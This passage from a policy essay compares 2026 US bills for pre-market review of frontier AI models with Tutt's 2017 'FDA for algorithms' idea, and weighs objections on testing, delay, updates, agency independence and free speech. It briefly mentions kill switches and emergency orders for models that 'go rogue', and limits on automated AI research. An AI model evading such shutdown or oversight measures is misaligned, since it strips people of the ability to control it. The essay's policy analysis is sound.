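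The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that counted both the original training and any substantial modification afterwards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. A regulator can check this number far more easily than it can decide whether a program is a "black box". But a model trained just below the threshold could be as dangerous as one just above it, and nearly all the hiring programs and driving systems that worried Tutt would presumably fall far below.

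The bill would put its heaviest duties on the developers that spend the most. According to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, independent organizations would continually assess whether "very large" developers' safety frameworks adequately reduced catastrophic risk. Those organizations would need a federal license, but the models would not. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also preempt new state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though states could still protect consumers and minors.

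So the July bill would let the government restrain companies without making them wait for permission. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was referred on July 23.

### Voluntary promises and a new task force

A voluntary accord followed in September, while opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to new models. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His support matters because the FRONTIER Act, which was before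 his committee, contained a similar measure in its emergency orders.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. This criticism is sound only if the government could already stop some releases, as the withdrawal of Fable suggests. After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

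By early December the task force had gone further and given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in *Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy. An auditor can tell the government that a company's safeguards are poor, but hiring one is not the same as getting permission to release a model.

### Three bills at the end of a Congress

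The plan closest to Tutt's is now the MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3, 2026. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and add that it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

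If they are right about the administration, the United States already has something like pre-market approval in practice, even though the executive order denies it. But Tutt also wanted published standards. Under a voluntary arrangement with a classified threshold, the public has little way of knowing what requirements a model had to meet.

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use addresses the weakness in pre-sale approval that the OpenAI incident exposed, although tests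 can themselves go wrong, as OpenAI's did.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, which would spare victims some of the work of tracing blame. Tutt left liability to an agency, but the draft would put it in the statute alongside review.

Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast companies' models grew in capability or the resources that went into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. In Tutt's terms, a regulator could step in before a program reached Type 4, whereas his plan only controlled what a company did with a program it had already built.

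Most of this would take effect 18 months after the law passed, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. AI can change a lot in 18 months, as the recent progress of OpenAI's research agents shows.

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on the same day as the SAFE outline, with the full text to follow, according to her release on Targeted News Service. The revised act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organizations to evaluate models. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan says they are still talking.

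MONITOR resembles drug law after 1962, because nothing could go on sale without approval. FRONTIER is closer to the 1938 drug law, because the government must step in to stop a model. SAFE falls somewhere between them, since it requires tests and compliance with standards beforehand but has the Commerce Secretary block bad releases instead of approving good ones. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because delays would hold companies back under MONITOR but put the public at risk under FRONTIER.

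All three bills depart from Tutt's wish for a single federal standard, because none would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift, and the July version of FRONTIER shows how recent it is. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A developer could therefore go through federal review and still face further rules in California or Utah.

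None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help Schiff and Trahan, but their bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

Other governments have adopted rules requiring some assessment before AI reaches the market. The European Union's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, which many developers can carry out themselves. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public generative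 AI that could influence public opinion.

| | Tutt (2017) | Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) | FRONTIER Act, revised (2026) | SAFE AI Act (2026) | MONITOR Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Complex, opaque and dangerous algorithms, judged by intended use | General-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | Frontier models; the July version drew the line at 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models | Advanced AI models |
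| When review happens | Before sale or deployment | When a company seeks a license | Continuously, in the July version | Before internal or external deployment | Before release |
| Evidence required | Studies against a performance standard | Programs for risk management, testing and incident reporting | Assessment by independent organizations | Government tests against federal standards | Evaluation by independent organizations |
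| Who can block release | A new federal agency | An independent oversight body | The federal government | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government, by withholding approval |
| Preempts state law? | Yes | Not addressed | Not stronger state laws | Not stronger state laws | Not stronger state laws |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law review article | Framework, never enacted | Revised proposal; July version pending in a House committee | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |

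## What are the strongest objections, and how do supporters reply?

Some objections hit Tutt's plan to approve programs for particular uses but miss the later plans for general-purpose models, and others do the reverse.

### What exactly would the agency approve?

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA. He and Ezell list what makes the system work for drugs. A drug is a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. Regulators know who is developing it, because companies must register drugs under study. They also know roughly what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials have enough patients to estimate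 how often it happens. New drugs are hard to sell in secret, because insurers usually pay only for drugs on their lists.

Frontier models meet few of these conditions. Anyone who trains a model on new data or connects it to other software may change what it can do, and nobody has settled when the altered version counts as a new product. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

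A harder problem is that a general-purpose model, which might write poems, check contracts and answer chemistry questions, has no single intended use. A drug's label names a disease and a dose, which determine who takes part in the trial, what counts as success and which side effects are tolerable. Many cancer drugs are poisonous, and the FDA approves them because untreated cancer is worse. An agency could approve a model one use at a time, but people would find new uses faster than anyone could run studies, and Tutt's proposed ban on off-label use would outlaw most of what they do with it. If the agency instead tested only for catastrophic abilities, it would have no measure of benefit to weigh against the risk, so it couldn't justify allowing a slightly dangerous model that is very useful while blocking an equally dangerous one that isn't.

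The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) therefore stresses testing for effectiveness as well as safety, and concludes that FDA-style review suits finished applications best. For the underlying models, it suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system and, at a minimum, requiring documentation of the models and their training data. If that is right, the objection mostly doesn't apply to Tutt's examples, since his driving, trading and hiring programs each had one job. It does apply when a company builds its hiring program on somebody else's general-purpose model, because the company seeking approval may not know how the model was trained or be able to test it properly.

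Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can measure the harms. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. With AI, people may not even be able to list all the events. Testers look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, none of the financial regulators' stress tests assumed a large enough fall in house prices. The harms may also spread even if the regulator rejects a model. A failed drug stays unused, but a thief could copy the model, or a laboratory in a country with weaker rules could build a similar one. These worries apply mainly to frontier models, since regulators can count some other harms, such as car crashes.

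The best reply comes from Carpenter and Ezell themselves, who point out that the FDA started without a veto over drugs and that its reviews improved along with pharmacology, statistics and trial design. AI regulation could develop in the same way, starting with registration, incident reports and better evaluations, and adding a veto once the tests could support one. Regulation would be easier if only a few companies could afford to build frontier models, and if regulators could detect secret training from the computing power it uses. Looser rules abroad would not necessarily undermine it, since European countries once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States and then moved toward American standards. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harms might occur while regulators were still learning, and might be hard to undo.

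AI Now gives a reason to introduce the veto sooner, citing the law scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. If AI is similar, good tests are scarce partly because companies don't need them to get products approved, so waiting for better tests before introducing the veto may take a long time.

### Delay, and who can afford it

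Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson make the free-market case against approval in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They expect established companies to help write the rules and then benefit from the burden on their rivals. They also argue that a general AI regulator would have no special expertise, because policing tools and video games take different knowledge to judge, and existing agencies already have much of it. The expertise argument is a good objection to Tutt's single agency, but it has less force against a regulator of frontier models, which would look for the same few dangers in every model.

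Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue against frontier licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, an image classifier of fixed accuracy became 44 times cheaper to train, and they put the cost of Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, at less than $1 million. Licensing would therefore delay the risks by a few years at most, while leaving a handful of companies in control. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant whom the model scored badly might get no interviews anywhere.

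The objection that licensing would protect incumbents conflicts with the objection that nobody could enforce it, since an unenforceable license wouldn't keep competitors out. Both could be true if honest small firms obeyed the rule and criminals ignored it. But large, visible companies build the most capable models first, so the rule would still apply where new dangers are likely to appear. A delay of a few years might also be worthwhile if people used it to prepare.

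The claim about delay is easier to test, because economists have studied how the FDA regulates medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Makers of low-risk Class I devices mostly only have to register. Class II devices usually need "510(k)" clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, the average cost was $24 million for clearance and $75 million for approval.

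Ariel Stern, in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined FDA device approvals from 1977 to 2007. The sample had 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first company in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the next one, which implies about 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimated that such a delay could cost about 8% of a product's expected lifetime revenue. Uncertainty about procedure contributed much more to the delay than the novelty of the technology, which had little effect. Review times for later entrants fell by about 40% when the FDA clarified what an application should contain.

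A new AI agency's early applicants would all be first movers, so their reviews would probably be slow. Stern's result also supports publishing standards before requiring approval, the order in which Tutt listed his proposed agency's powers.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a less strictly regulated class. Rogers compared them with similar devices that stayed in their class or moved later, and found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the change.

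| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140–315% | Patent filings rose modestly |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Serious adverse events | No statistically significant change | Significant fall |

Prices of outpatient procedures using the devices that were moved to Class I also fell by 32%. The biggest gains in innovation came from smaller firms with less regulatory experience, as Thierer and Chilson would expect.

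ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), an earlier summary of the research, reported that hospitalizations related to the devices rose after the move from Class III to Class II, though deaths and life-threatening events did not. Rogers attributes the improvement in safety after the move to Class I partly to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with federal requirements, but they lost that defense once those requirements no longer applied. Safety improved most at larger firms, which can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt.

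The preemption Tutt favored might weaken the pressure from liability that seems to have made lightly regulated devices safer. The SAFE AI draft avoids this problem by combining review with liability.

But Rogers studied only established types of device, and warns that relaxing review while people are still discovering how a product fails can raise the risk. Supporters of approval have better evidence for newer and riskier products. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing before sale. They estimated that fear of bad products would shut down the market if regulators required no tests. American requirements were close to the best level, and more testing before sale could have increased the market's total value to Europeans by 20%. Together, the studies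 suggest strict review for new and dangerous products, with a way to relax it as evidence accumulates.

The objection about delay applies to both kinds of plan, but more strongly to Tutt's. A $75 million review could bankrupt a small company that makes hiring software, while a company that can afford to train a frontier model could probably pay for the review.

### Software that keeps changing

Thierer and Chilson point out that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be out of date before it was complete. The law professor Nicholson Price had also worried about rigid regulation in medicine. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017), he proposed that developers disclose the information behind their algorithms so that doctors, hospitals and insurers could evaluate them alongside the FDA, including after the algorithms were in use.

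In *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, Solow-Niederman (2020) is more pessimistic about agencies. She argues that the speed, complexity and unpredictability of AI strain the usual methods of administrative law, and that an "FDA for algorithms" or a federal robotics commission would be of limited use. Large private firms also have far more money and expertise than the government. She wants the public to govern the data that goes into AI as well as the consequences of its outputs. Governing the data could influence a program before its developer had anything to submit for approval, but someone would still need to check whether the finished program was safe.

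Critics can point to the FDA's own record with AI. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counted 1,247 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market. The agency had cleared 1,195 of them (96%) as substantially equivalent to an existing device and placed only 16 in Class III. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024.

Kim argues that comparing a new device with an older one, which may tell a reviewer a lot about a catheter, is nearly worthless for machine learning, because two models with the same design and training data can still perform differently. The maker of WRDensity, an AI program for interpreting breast images, relied on equivalence to an earlier device. That device's maker had done the same, in a chain that goes back to 1991 and includes products with no AI. Kim also cites a 2024 study in which only 3% of AI devices had a disclosed clinical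 trial, and a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 radiology AI systems did worse on outside data than on the data their developers had used.

People may also start using approved programs for purposes they weren't approved for. The FDA allows one stroke program to flag scans for a doctor's urgent attention, but not to make the diagnosis. Kim fears that if its warnings usually prove right, doctors may start treating them as a diagnosis without anyone having tested the program for that.

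Kim calls the FDA's process rubber-stamping, which seems too strong if clearance costs an average of $24 million. But the FDA, Tutt's model, seldom gives AI the full review he wanted. Kim still builds on Tutt's article and considers regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a dedicated center for it inside the FDA.

The FDA handles frequent updates through a "predetermined change control plan". The developer states in its application which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. This covers routine retraining, but the developer has to foresee the change, and developers of general-purpose models often discover new abilities only after training. The FDA itself has not settled how to handle such models. In August 2026, it asked the public how it should assess the risks of medical devices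 that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward.

Supporters of approval can reply that oversight after sale has a poor record too. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. AI Now argues that a regulator has the most leverage before a product goes on sale, when the company still needs its approval. Price's shared oversight also depends on doctors and insurers who can refuse a bad product, and most people who use a chatbot have no such expert to screen it for them.

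Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reporting and outside audits with government oversight, partly because they wouldn't require a drastic increase in government capacity. An agency could combine these measures with approvals that expire or that cover only a stated range of changes. Tutt's plan needs an addition of this kind, as would a frontier law that reviewed each model only once. The continual assessments in the July version of the FRONTIER Act come closer to solving the problem.

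### Independence, politics and speech

The insulation from politics that Tutt wanted has become harder to provide. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court left in place the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Tutt used as his model, but held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing its single director at will.

Tutt's fallback, a commission, no longer offers much protection either. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss a Federal Trade Commissioner without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent. The administration had told Rebecca Slaughter only that her continued service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor,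 upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the decision allows the president to dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will.

The ruling's reasoning applies closely to the agency Tutt proposed. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers, which the president must be able to control. Tutt had praised the Bureau for combining much the same powers. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

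Congress could still make political interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that would need support from both parties, though it warns that such rules could slow or paralyze an agency. Supporters can also point out that the FDA kept thalidomide off the market even though its commissioner has never had protection from dismissal. The reviewer who held the drug up was a civil servant. But *Slaughter* left open how far the president can dismiss lower officials, and the Congressional Research Service thinks it may affect civil-service protections too. The 2026 bills that give decisions to the Commerce Secretary never offered independence.

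The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies out of political favor. But it considered the government's informal vetting of models, as in the Fable episode, worse in some ways. A regulator bound by a statute would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks, hear criticism and appeals, and stay within the powers Congress had granted. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over restrictions that the government had justified with verbal evidence, without a report from an expert-led evaluation. Cato still opposes drug-style approval and wants a narrow law that covers only significant risks. Its comparison is a strong argument against the view that defeating a licensing bill would keep politics out of AI.

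Cato considers retaliation especially likely because AI can produce expressive content. Thierer and Chilson raise a related constitutional objection, arguing that if computer code is speech, then so are algorithms. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before it happens, and a rule against releasing a model without permission looks like prior restraint.

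Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think such a rule would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. In their view, the amendment likely protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. It likely doesn't protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, because they instruct a machine and don't communicate anything between people. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing a license to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with him on source code, which people can read, but the appeals court did not extend the protection to object code, which only machines use. The ruling isn't binding, so the question remains open.

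Even if courts protected models as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to treat approval as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing procedure with legal safeguards that is easier to defend than an outright ban on publication. A law that classified AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The free-speech objection therefore barely applies to Tutt's driving software. It has some force against frontier licensing, and would have more if Congress also restricted what researchers could publish.

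Mark and Scher think slow agency rulemaking is a bigger obstacle to approval than free speech. The safeguards Cato wants, such as giving reasons and hearing appeals, would add to the delay. Congress could set a deadline for each review, as it did in the 1938 drug law, but it would then have to decide whether a model could go on sale if the agency missed the deadline.
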